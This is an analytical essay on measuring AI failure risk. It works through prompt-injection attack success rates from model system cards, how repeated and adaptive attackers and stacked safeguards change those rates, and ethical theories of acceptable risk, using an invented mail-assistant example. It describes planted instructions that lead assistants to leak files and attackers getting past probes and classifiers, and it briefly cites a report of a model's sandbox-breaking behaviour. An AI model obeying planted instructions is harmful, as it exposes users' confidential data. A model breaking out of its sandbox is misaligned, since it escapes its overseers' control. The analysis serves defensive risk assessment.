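Two assistants can have the same failure rate and behave very differently. Suppose an erratic assistant obeys any planted instruction at random one time in 100, while a predictable one always obeys one wording in 100 and ignores the rest. If an attacker sends one message to 1,000 inboxes, the erratic assistant leaks about ten files. The predictable assistant usually leaks none, but it leaks one from every inbox if the attacker has found a wording it obeys. Both leak ten files per campaign on average. Real models are probably somewhere in between. In the system card for Claude Fable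 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic worries about something like the predictable kind, where a single email sent to a thousand inboxes works on every agent asked to summarise it.

The choice of inputs also matters when nobody is attacking. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A rate measured on one fixed list of prompts may therefore not hold if the same requests are worded slightly differently. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator state the range of inputs along with the acceptable failure probability. The statistical tool they recommend varies inputs at random within that range. It treats failures as natural accidents, as aviation engineers do, and they do not claim that the result holds against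 an attacker.

### Repeated attempts

If one attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attacks are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 63 per cent in 100 and 99 per cent in 500. These figures hold only if the result of one try does not affect the next and the chance of success is the same every time.

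manveerc reports that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 50 per cent of the time with "unbounded attempts". These figures come from tests of computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's card confirms both figures for the model with its safeguards on and extended thinking enabled, except that the attempts were not unbounded. The attacker, an automated tool called Shade from the security firm Gray Swan, had 200.

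With p at 8 per cent, the formula gives a 57 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries. Over 200 tries, the chance that every attack fails would be about one in 17 million by the same formula. Yet the attacker succeeded in only half of the scenarios.

The gap arises because 8 per cent is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. All the card's 200-attempt percentages for computer use are multiples of one-fourteenth, and the later system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the number of computer-use scenarios as 14, so 50 per cent means seven scenarios. Suppose attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time in seven scenarios and never in the other seven. The average would be 8 per cent, but after 200 tries the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all of the first seven and none of the others, giving 50 per cent. This split is a guess that fits the figures.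 More generally, if tries within each scenario are independent and scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula will always overstate an attacker's success over several tries.

In the Opus 5 results with thinking enabled and safeguards off, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 7.5 per cent of attempts in that scenario and in none of the 2,600 attempts across the other 13.

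The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows a similar gap between attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 after one, ten and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan and Anthropic later corrected grading errors in the benchmark, so the rise in the rates is more informative than their exact values.

| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured | Source |
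|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use, safeguards on | 8.0% | 200 | Over 99.99% | 50% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use, safeguards off | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% | Anthropic |
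| Claude Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% | Anthropic |

The prediction for Fable 5.1 is close, but it rests on two successful attacks that happened to fall in different scenarios, which is too few to test the prediction. With extended thinking, Shade broke six of the 14 scenarios against Sonnet 4.6 with the safeguards off and seven with them on. That difference of one scenario is also too small to show that the safeguards made the model more vulnerable.

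The levelling-off at 50 per cent means that a patient attacker will almost certainly succeed in half of the situations tested, and the owner of an assistant can't tell in advance whether theirs is one of them. The formula can also err in the other direction, because the success rate of an attacker who learns from each failure may rise faster than the first attempt would suggest.

### How the attacker's effort changes the rate

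An AI system's failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill, time and knowledge of the system, so it reflects the attacker as well as the system. This differs from the failure rate of a relief valve, which does not depend on anyone's intent.

The system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 contain an extreme example of how a measured failure rate can depend on the test. Both include tests with the same 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with thinking enabled. In September, it reported 2.68 per cent for the same model. The rate probably rose because the test now included a product feature that passes some requests to an older, weaker model. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of the Shade attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93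 per cent of attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker, at 9.26 per cent, but better against the stronger one, at 56.87 per cent. A buyer relying on the older figures would have picked the model that was weaker against the stronger attacker. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally do much better than tests with known attacks suggest.

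Anthropic calls the stronger version a useful stress test but does not think it resembles real threats, since the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair when the target is a single company's private system, but weaker when it is a product on general sale, because an attacker could buy a copy to practise on and would then need only one attempt against the victim.

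The stronger attacker broke every coding scenario against Opus 5, which also weakens an explanation that seemed reasonable in February. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking had a success rate of zero in coding tests, and manveerc attributed this to the structure of code, which would make planted instructions easy to detect. The two tests involved different models, so they don't settle the question, but the earlier result may have been due more to the attacker used than to anything about code.

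A benchmark can change while keeping its name. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection, the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent in the July card and 4.8 per cent in the September card. Between the two cards, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with the hand-over to older models switched on. On the September version, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 per cent. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2 per cent, and most of the rest scored between 24 and 53 per cent.

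Attack success rates also depend on the setting. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards and with thinking enabled, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7 per cent of attempts in coding and 31.5 per cent in a browser. VentureBeat said in June 2026 that other developers did not break their rates down in this way. An attack success rate is therefore usable only when reported with the setting, the safeguards in force, the attacker, the number of attempts and the date.

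### Whether 99 per cent is a failing grade

Some security engineers say that 99 per cent is a failing grade. An ordinary fault occurs by chance, but an attacker will search for the one message in 100 that works and then reuse it, with a success rate closer to 100 per cent than to 1 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* more mildly describes a 1 per cent success rate for an adaptive attacker as still a meaningful risk. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in the general case, although he thinks defenders are getting much better at blocking specific kinds of attack.

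manveerc argues that owners can limit the losses even if they can't prevent every attack from succeeding, and describes an email agent that can write drafts but not send them. Its access expires after 15 minutes, and network rules let it contact only the mail provider. If an attack succeeds, the result is an odd draft that a person can delete. Srivastava asks more generally for limits on the size, rate, scope and duration of any single failure.

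If a mail assistant leaks 100 files a year, and 25 of those leaks do harm at an average cost of $40,000, the yearly loss is $1 million. Restricting the assistant to the current conversation, so that no leak can cost more than $1,000, would cut that loss to at most $25,000. But an attacker whose message always works could still send it to 100,000 inboxes and cause up to $100 million of damage. So the owners also need to limit the number of leaks, such as with a rule that suspends sending across the whole service after 20 suspicious messages. With both limits, one campaign could cost them about $20,000.

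The failing-grade view is right about an assistant that can reach a company's whole archive, and about any irreversible loss, such as the publication of a medical record. It is too strict for an assistant whose failures are all small and whose owners can stop it quickly. In both cases the 99 per cent figure is unreliable, because a better attacker can reduce it to 9 per cent, as happened to Opus 5. A limit on losses is more reliable, provided that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

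### Multiplying layers of protection

If a filter misses 1 per cent of attacks, the obvious remedy is to add another. Chemical engineers calculate how much an extra layer reduces risk using a standard method called layers of protection analysis, which they developed in the 1990s. They take one cause and one consequence at a time, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer won't work when it's needed.

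Suppose a plant's cooling fails once in ten years, and an automatic shutdown and a relief valve each fail on one demand in 100. The expected frequency of an explosion is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Engineers may count a protection layer only if someone can validate its performance and it works independently of the initial fault and the other layers. An alarm that runs on the same power supply as the failed cooling pump does not count.

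The same method applied to two mail filters that each miss 1 per cent gives 0.01 × 0.01, or one attack in 10,000. At 10,000 attacks a year, that is one leak a year. The general rule, which holds whether or not the filters are independent, is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed)

The last term is the probability that filter B misses an attack that filter A has already missed. It equals 1 per cent only if the two filters' misses are independent. If we don't know how their misses are related, the combined miss rate could be anything from zero to 1 per cent. Srivastava uses bounds of this kind, which go back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and requires analysts to disclose failures with shared causes.

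Reliability engineers often handle common-cause failures by assuming that a fixed fraction of each layer's failures, written β, have a cause that disables both layers. With p as the miss rate of each filter,

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, both filters miss an attack with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one attack in 900. The mail assistant would then leak about 11 files a year instead of one. Ten of the 11 come from the shared cause and would remain even if the second filter caught everything else, so adding that filter can reduce leaks by at most a factor of ten.

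Filters that share no components can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and two filters built by different companies each miss a tenth of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each filter misses 1 per cent of attacks overall. Even if the two filters' misses are independent among the hard attacks, both filters miss one attack in 1,000, ten times the rate predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Variation in difficulty therefore helps the attacker when a defender stacks filters, although it helps the defender when an attacker makes repeated attempts, because some scenarios never produce a failure.

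Management can be a common cause too, as it was at Bhopal, where cost-cutting weakened several protections at the same time.

### How independent AI safeguards are

Anthropic protects some products with two safeguards. Probes inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. The Opus 5 card states that the two layers "fail independently" because they act at different points. In browser tests with both safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, a result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called a big deal.

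Zero successful attacks is a good result, but it doesn't show that the two safeguards fail independently, because safeguards at different points can still miss the same attacks. The attacker made ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in all, and about 48 succeeded against the model without safeguards. If each safeguard independently missed a fifth of those 48, about two would get through, and a result of zero would not be surprising. Zero would also be unsurprising if the safeguards shared some failures but each missed fewer attacks.

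The tests with the stronger Shade attacker are a better check because Anthropic ran them with and without the probes. The last column below divides the rate with probes by the rate without them. This ratio is only an estimate of the share of attacks that beat the model and also get past the probes, out of all those that beat the model, because the two rates come from separate runs.

| Model | Success rate without probes | Success rate with probes | Share that also gets past the probes |
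|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 93% |

The share ranges from 20 to 93 per cent, but it should be about the same in every row if the probes' misses had nothing to do with the models' failures. Multiplying by the 20 per cent from Opus 5 would have predicted a success rate of about 4 per cent for Sonnet 5 with thinking, when the actual rate was almost 16 per cent. The few attacks good enough to beat Sonnet 5 may also be the ones that the probes miss, or the probes may work less well on Sonnet 5. In machine learning, a probe usually reads the internal state of the model it is attached to. If these probes do so, they are not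 very independent of the model.

The probes also did little to stop a persistent attacker. They cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within its 200 attempts.

Models also share weaknesses. For its September benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, so the benchmark can't show how common such attacks are, but there are evidently plenty of them. In the browser tests that Anthropic reported the same month, the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 6.04 per cent of attempts still succeeded against Fable 5 and 0.28 per cent against Sonnet 5. The overlap in weaknesses therefore varies about twentyfold between models from a single company, which makes any standard value of β for "two AI models" hard to defend.

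This evidence supports McDermid and colleagues' warning against using a model to guard itself. manveerc recommends having a separate model review irreversible actions, but concedes that the two models share architectural vulnerabilities. Such a reviewer may still be worth having, as long as no one multiplies the two models' miss rates as if their failures were independent.

One safeguard can weaken another. To prevent misuse by users, Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and pass them to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, but this exposed those users to attacks through the older models. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, about 64 per cent of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In the browser tests without the other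 safeguards, 21 of 29 successful attacks came through one of the older models.

The comparison somewhat favours Fable 5.1, because the classifier routes requests between the models, and the ones it diverts may be harder to handle safely. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the hand-over made no visible difference, with one success in 1,653 runs through the older model and four in 5,471 runs without it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, still hands blocked requests to older models, but blocks fewer of them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.

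Layers that work in unrelated ways come closer to failing independently, which is required for multiplying their failure rates. The mail server rule checks only a file's label and destination, so clever wording has no effect on it. It misses some leaks because staff have labelled only half of the confidential files. If a filter in front of the rule lets 100 attacks through, the rule should therefore stop about 50 leaks. But if attackers learn which kinds of file staff forget to label and ask only for those, all 100 leaks will get past the rule.

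## What it means to call the remaining risk acceptable

Suppose the owners of the imaginary mail assistant improve its controls until it leaks only ten files a year. They will probably call the remaining risk acceptable, which could mean that their clients tolerate it, that imposing it is right, that it is worth bearing for now, or that it is too small to bother with. Each claim needs different evidence, and a risk can be acceptable in one of these senses but not the others.

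### Accepted, acceptable, tolerable and negligible

People accept a risk in fact when they keep running it or let others impose it on them. The evidence is their behaviour, such as clients renewing their contracts. A program manager who signs for a Medium risk under the US military standard also accepts it, but the signature doesn't show whether the exposed soldiers were treated fairly.

Whether a risk is ethically acceptable depends on the reasons for imposing it. Taebi (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, warns that policymakers tend to focus on social acceptance and can miss ethical problems, particularly with technologies whose risks cross borders or generations. People who haven't been born yet can't protest against a waste dump. Present-day acceptance can also mislead, since a client may renew its contract only because nobody told it about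 the leaks. Taebi considers social acceptance and ethical acceptability mostly complementary and wants regulators to study both.

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones in *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), guidance from DE&S, its equipment branch. A risk is tolerable when people are willing to live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and keep it under review so that they can reduce it further. A risk is acceptable when society will take it without further mitigation.

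A team that accepts a tolerable risk therefore still has work to do. DE&S gives the example of a military system with an unacceptable risk. Modifying the system would solve the problem but take a long time, while a weaker interim control could quickly bring the risk into the tolerable range. The team may keep using the system with the interim control, as long as it has a funded plan for the modification and doesn't delay the work purely to save money. The mail assistant's owners could likewise have people approve every outgoing message while engineers build a better server rule. If the owners dropped the server project to save money, the risk would no longer be tolerable, even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

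A negligible risk is a very small one. Holmes, in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, places it at the bottom of a scale that rises through "broadly acceptable" and "tolerable" to "unacceptable". Holmes worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, which also attaches numbers to this scale. An acceptable risk can be much larger than a negligible one. For example, a patient may reasonably accept a one-in-fifty chance of dying in an operation if the disease would probably kill them without it. A risk that is negligible on average may also be severe for the people who bear it.

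### A rare failure that falls on one group

Suppose 40 of the assistant's 20,000 clients are refuges for people who have fled violent partners. Former partners have a strong motive to plant instructions in mail to a refuge, so eight of the ten leaks each year come from refuges. Each of those eight leaks reveals where a resident is living. These numbers, like the others in the mail example, are invented.

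| Clients | Number of clients | Leaks per year | Leaks per client per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients | 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Refuges | 40 | 8 | 1 in 5 |
| Everyone else | 19,960 | 2 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Overall, the service leaks only once in 100 million messages, but a refuge faces about 2,000 times the risk of any other client. The refuge's residents also did not choose the assistant.

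Measures designed for large disasters would miss this problem, because the leaks happen one at a time. DE&S observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It lists particularly vulnerable victims as a separate reason for concern, and allows stricter criteria for the public than for trained staff who work with the equipment.

### People already run similar risks

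One way to justify a risk is to point out that people already run similar ones. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of technology. The argument needs three premises. The first two are that accident records reveal a consistent pattern in the risks people accept, and that this pattern lasts long enough to guide future decisions. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes Starr as assuming both. The third, which turns the pattern into a moral limit, is that a new risk is acceptable if it is no greater than the risks people already run for a similar benefit.

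Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones, and that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and found that the risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on only three points, because Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so the data did not support a fixed ratio of 1,000.

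The results also depended heavily on how Starr valued the benefits. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another plausible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control over a risk plays an important part in whether people accept it. They objected to Starr's numbers, which other writers had begun to treat almost as laws of behaviour despite his caveats.

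Even with better data, accident records would show only which risks people have accepted, often with poor information and few alternatives, not which risks they should have to accept. In the refuge case, residents already face a high risk that a former partner will find them through a relative or a tracked phone, so using existing risk as the standard would give the people in most danger the least protection. Starr's distinction helps a little, because residents did not choose the assistant and so deserve the stricter standard for involuntary risks. But Starr's data don't show how much stricter it should be.

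Comparisons with everyday risks are still useful for explaining how large a risk is. They can't justify imposing it.

### The benefits outweigh the harms

Another answer is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed the total harms, with each harm weighted by its probability. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, lists this among nine principles from the literature and notes that it is the traditional criterion in risk analysis. The criterion assumes that benefits and harms fit on a single scale, and that it doesn't matter who receives which. It is worth taking seriously because refusing a useful technology also harms people, who are easy to overlook.

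Suppose the assistant saves each client $1,000 a year, or $20 million in all, and analysts value the harm from revealing a resident's address at $500,000. Eight leaks would do $4 million of harm, a fifth of the benefit. But most of the benefit goes to organisations that bear almost none of the risk, and a refuge resident who has to flee again gets nothing from the time an accountant has saved. This differs from accepting pain today for better health next year, which can be reasonable because the same person gets both.

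A stricter version of the principle also requires that no alternative achieve the same ends with a higher expected value. Switching off the assistant for all 40 refuges would sacrifice $40,000 of benefit a year and prevent $4 million of harm, so the present arrangement passes the looser version but fails the stricter one. The stricter version protects the residents only because protecting them is cheap. If protecting them required a redesign costing $5 million a year, leaving them exposed would have the higher expected value.

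Regulators can apply the "equity based" criterion that Holmes describes, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. This can lead to a limit on the risk that any individual may be made to bear, whatever the benefits to others. The HSE combines this criterion with a comparison of costs and benefits and an expectation of good technical practice.

Starr also recognised that concentrated harm can be worse than the same amount of harm spread thinly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes what Starr called an individual value system, in which disabling one person for a year is considered worse for society than disabling 365 people for a day each. Weighting harms this way would make the refuge leaks count as more serious, but a large enough benefit to other people could still outweigh them.

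### Consent, and a share in the benefit

People may take risks with their own lives. If someone understands a risk and freely agrees to it, the person imposing it doesn't seem to wrong them. Van de Poel notes that doctors often apply this principle to individual patients, and that some writers have proposed it for technological risks.

The refuge arrangement fails this test. The refuge's manager agreed to use the assistant, but the residents did not, and they may not know it exists. Telling them would not be enough, because someone whose alternative is a violent home is hardly free to turn down a bed because of the software the refuge uses.

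Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would forbid almost everything. Every person named in a client's mail could veto the assistant, even if their risk was tiny. No road or power station could meet this requirement either, because someone nearby would always refuse.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable criterion in 2003. As van de Poel quotes it, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that benefits that person. For example, pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with lorries, but they benefit from the food lorries deliver, and lorry drivers face the same risk when they cross the road. The criterion does not require everyone's consent, but it does not allow a large gain for one group to offset a serious danger to another.

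Refuge residents may gain something from the assistant if it gives staff more time to help them. But the arrangement is hard to call equitable when their refuge faces 2,000 times the risk of an accountant's office, so Hansson's criterion gives the right answer in this case. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how much of society belongs to the "system". The company could count every benefit residents get from email, or from computers generally, and claim that these outweigh the risk. The criterion works best when applied to the narrowest system that someone could change without losing the benefit, which here is the assistant's service to refuges.

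### A fair procedure

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats acceptable risk as a choice between options, so whether a level of risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Ten leaks a year might be acceptable if the only alternative were a courier who lost 50 files, and unacceptable if a server rule that was easy to add could stop them all.

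Choosing between options involves values as well as facts, and reasonable people disagree about values. Some therefore argue that a decision's legitimacy depends on how people reach it. They say decision-makers should hear from those affected, make their evidence public and answer for the result. This approach has a practical advantage over the other principles, because people can often agree on what counts as a fair hearing even when they can't agree on how bad it is to leak someone's address.

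But a fair procedure can still produce an unfair result. Refuges make up 0.2 per cent of the assistant's clients and would lose any vote if the other clients wanted to keep the assistant unchanged. Including the residents would let them be heard but wouldn't guarantee them any protection, and giving them a veto would bring back the problem with consent. So the procedure's results need to stay within some limit, such as a maximum risk for any individual.

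Decision-makers may also be unsure which moral principle is right. One proposal is to give each moral theory a probability, score every option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest average. Van de Poel illustrates it with a government that is considering a lockdown during a pandemic. The government gives a probability of 0.3 to utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total benefit, 0.5 to a theory of social justice, and 0.2 to a libertarian theory. A full lockdown scores 20, 50 and 0 under the three theories:

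0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 31

No lockdown and a partial lockdown both average 26, so the full lockdown wins. But moral theories seldom come with numerical scores. If they only rank the options, with three points for the best and one for the worst, the partial lockdown wins with an average of 2.3, compared with 2.0 for a full lockdown and 1.7 for none.

Van de Poel rejects the method because different theories may share no common scale, and because an average doesn't give the people affected a reason they can assess. The alternative is to deliberate, adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Deliberation is slower and less definite, but it would require the company to explain to refuge residents why they should bear the risk.

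### When misalignment is acceptable

*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to robots that keep learning after they enter service. It argues that engineers can never completely rule out misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with human values, because people disagree about which values to choose and who may choose them, values change, and engineers may be unable to teach a machine every complexity and exception in those values. Even a very closely aligned robot could learn something unacceptable, so making a robot as aligned as possible does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

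One proposal is that misalignment is acceptable only when the remaining risk is limited, justified and modifiable. The analogy is a playground, where children will sometimes fall however careful the designer is. The designer can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft, and parents can ask how often children fall and which of them get hurt.

"Limited" means the harm the system can do has credible limits. Van Lier and colleagues consider the probability and severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. Small harms that add up also count. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair.

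This condition seems necessary. Suppose every client agrees to give the mail assistant access to its whole archive, and a panel reviews the decision monthly. One leak could expose everything before the panel first meets, and neither the agreement nor the review would undo it. But van Lier and colleagues also describe the condition as reducing risk as far as reasonably possible, which is a different test, because a company can do everything reasonable and still have no ceiling on its losses. They insist elsewhere that taking every available measure does not make the remaining risk acceptable, so the test should be whether losses have a ceiling.

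Whether the remaining risk is "justified" depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a system might endanger only a few people but place the entire burden on workers or vulnerable users. Limiting the harm isn't enough. In the refuge case, reducing the damage from each leak would help the residents, but they would still bear nearly all the risk of a service that mostly benefits others.

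"Modifiable" means that people can revise the assessment when circumstances change. In the playground, for example, hotter summers have led to children burning themselves on the equipment. The mail assistant's risk could change much faster, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Not every acceptable risk has to be open to revision, since a patient under anaesthetic can't reconsider the operation, but the risk from a product that will be in use for years does.

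Revising a risk assessment is of little use if nobody can change the system. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't take the model back if it later decides the risk is too high. Van Lier and colleagues appear to want both the assessment and the system to be open to revision. They would introduce robots gradually, first in places such as museums and hospitals and only later in homes, as a social experiment that people can adapt or stop.

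Whether the three conditions are sufficient depends on what "justified" means. If it means only that the company has published its reasons, the conditions are not sufficient, because the company could publish the $20 million calculation and leave the refuges exposed. If it means that the reasons are good, the conditions are nearly sufficient, but people still have to choose between the principles of Starr, Hansson and the others. Van Lier and colleagues identify the right questions but don't establish which answers would be acceptable.

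They also judge one system at a time. A refuge might use five AI products, each with a small and well-justified risk, and its residents would face the combined risk. For military equipment, DE&S asks project teams to consider the combined risk, so that no single project uses up the whole "risk budget". Nobody is responsible for doing this for the AI products in a refuge.

Van Lier and colleagues leave open how their framework would apply to systems based on language models. For robots, they rely partly on the body, because people can roughly anticipate what a machine can do from its form and surroundings, as they do with animals. A mail assistant has no body, but its tools limit it in a similar way. If it has no tool for sending mail, it can't mail a file to a stranger, whatever it has learned. The framework should therefore suit assistants with a few well-defined tools better than agents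 that can operate a whole computer.

### Who may decide

Van Lier and colleagues would have a group of experts decide whether a robot is acceptable in a particular setting. The group could include practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. It could approve the robot, reject it or ask for the risk to be reduced first. This fits awkwardly with their concern about who has the power to accept a risk, unless people such as the refuge residents have a real say in the group.

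Khlaaf and West, of the US-based AI Now Institute, distinguish more sharply between estimating a risk and accepting it. They rely on Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail and what harm will follow, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that harm to accept in return for the benefits, because that is a question about public values. Starr therefore held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, and that letting experts also decide whether to accept it is a sign of an autocratic society.

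According to Khlaaf and West, the United States has largely followed this division of labour for safety-critical systems, with elected representatives, regulators and experts all helping to set limits. No public body has agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, and Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits instead. These organisations have an interest in the outcome, and Khlaaf and West think talk of an arms race with China has made these organisations too willing to accept danger. They are mainly concerned about military AI, where the people exposed include civilians who have no vote in the country deploying it.

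Some evidence suggests that companies decide how much risk is acceptable without consulting outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for how it defined its risk tolerance. The assessment found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk they would accept or sought regulators' views. It also found no attempt to justify departures from the norms of other industries.

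Starr's own career complicates the argument, because he recommended numerical limits for nuclear power based on the risks of ordinary life. His 1969 method would also have derived limits from accident statistics without a vote. Recommending a limit does not impose it, but a recommendation from the person who produced the estimates has a lot of influence.

Estimates also depend on value judgments. An analyst who reports one leak in 100 million messages says nothing false but leaves out the refuges. Holmes warns that people who don't share the values behind an assessment may reject its result, and gives the example of the Brent Spar, an oil platform that its owner proposed to dump at sea. The proposal caused a public controversy even though the company's assessment showed little potential harm to the environment. Technologists can't avoid these judgments, but they can report results for each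 affected group and show how the estimate changes with the denominator.

The most practical reply to Khlaaf and West is that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable while no public limit exists. A company that releases a mail assistant has accepted some rate of leaks, whether or not it has written the number down. Delaying the release until a legislature sets a limit is also a decision, and it leaves people without the help the assistant would have given them.

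Khlaaf and West want AI in military and safety-critical systems to meet the limits that already apply to those systems. A language model that helps control an aircraft would have to satisfy aviation rules. This is convincing where such limits exist, but a mail assistant has no obvious predecessor to take a limit from, so its owners will have to choose one.

Having to choose a limit does not give a company the authority to call the remaining risk acceptable. At most, the company's limit can make the risk tolerable in the Ministry of Defence's sense, meaning that people bear it for now while someone keeps it under review. The company should publish the limit, the reasons for it and the groups most exposed to the risk, and should replace the limit when a public body sets a stricter one.

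### How much AI risk the public would accept

Giving the public a say also has critics. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) discusses cases in which many people want to restrict a technology they believe is dangerous but scientific experts believe is safe. A government then has to choose between respecting people's preferences and following the best available science.

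With AI, the disagreement may be reversed. The University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025, and 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares this standard with expert forecasts, which imply a risk 4,000 times higher. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), AI experts put the figure at 30,000 times.

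The aviation benchmark is a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which roughly matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. The 600,000 figure is a forecast. Much of it presumably comes from small chances of enormous disasters, and estimates of those chances vary widely depending on which experts are asked.

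The 94 per cent figure is good evidence that Australians want strict standards for AI. It is weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept, because people give up nothing by asking for aviation-level safety in a survey. They might answer differently if a safer assistant were slower or cost twice as much.

Applying the aviation standard to AI also requires choosing a denominator. If one message counts as one flight, the mail assistant's rate of one leak in 100 million messages is better than the aviation figure, even though there is one leak a year for every five refuges. A more useful survey would describe a particular failure, the people it harms and the cost of preventing it, and then ask how often respondents would accept it. It would also need to include enough people from the exposed group for their answers to show in the results.

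Public concern may not produce a limit soon. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but considers the issue a low priority. Politicians who follow those priorities will have little reason to hurry, and the interim limits companies set for themselves could stay in force for years.

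## How a numerical limit is chosen and justified

Until a legislature or regulator sets a limit on AI failures, companies have to choose their own. They can borrow four methods from older industries. Engineers can divide a fixed ceiling among the possible causes of an accident, keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost far too much, compare a new system with whatever it replaces, or weigh costs against benefits. For the imaginary mail assistant, these methods produce limits that differ by a factor of 400.

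### A ceiling divided among causes: one in a billion

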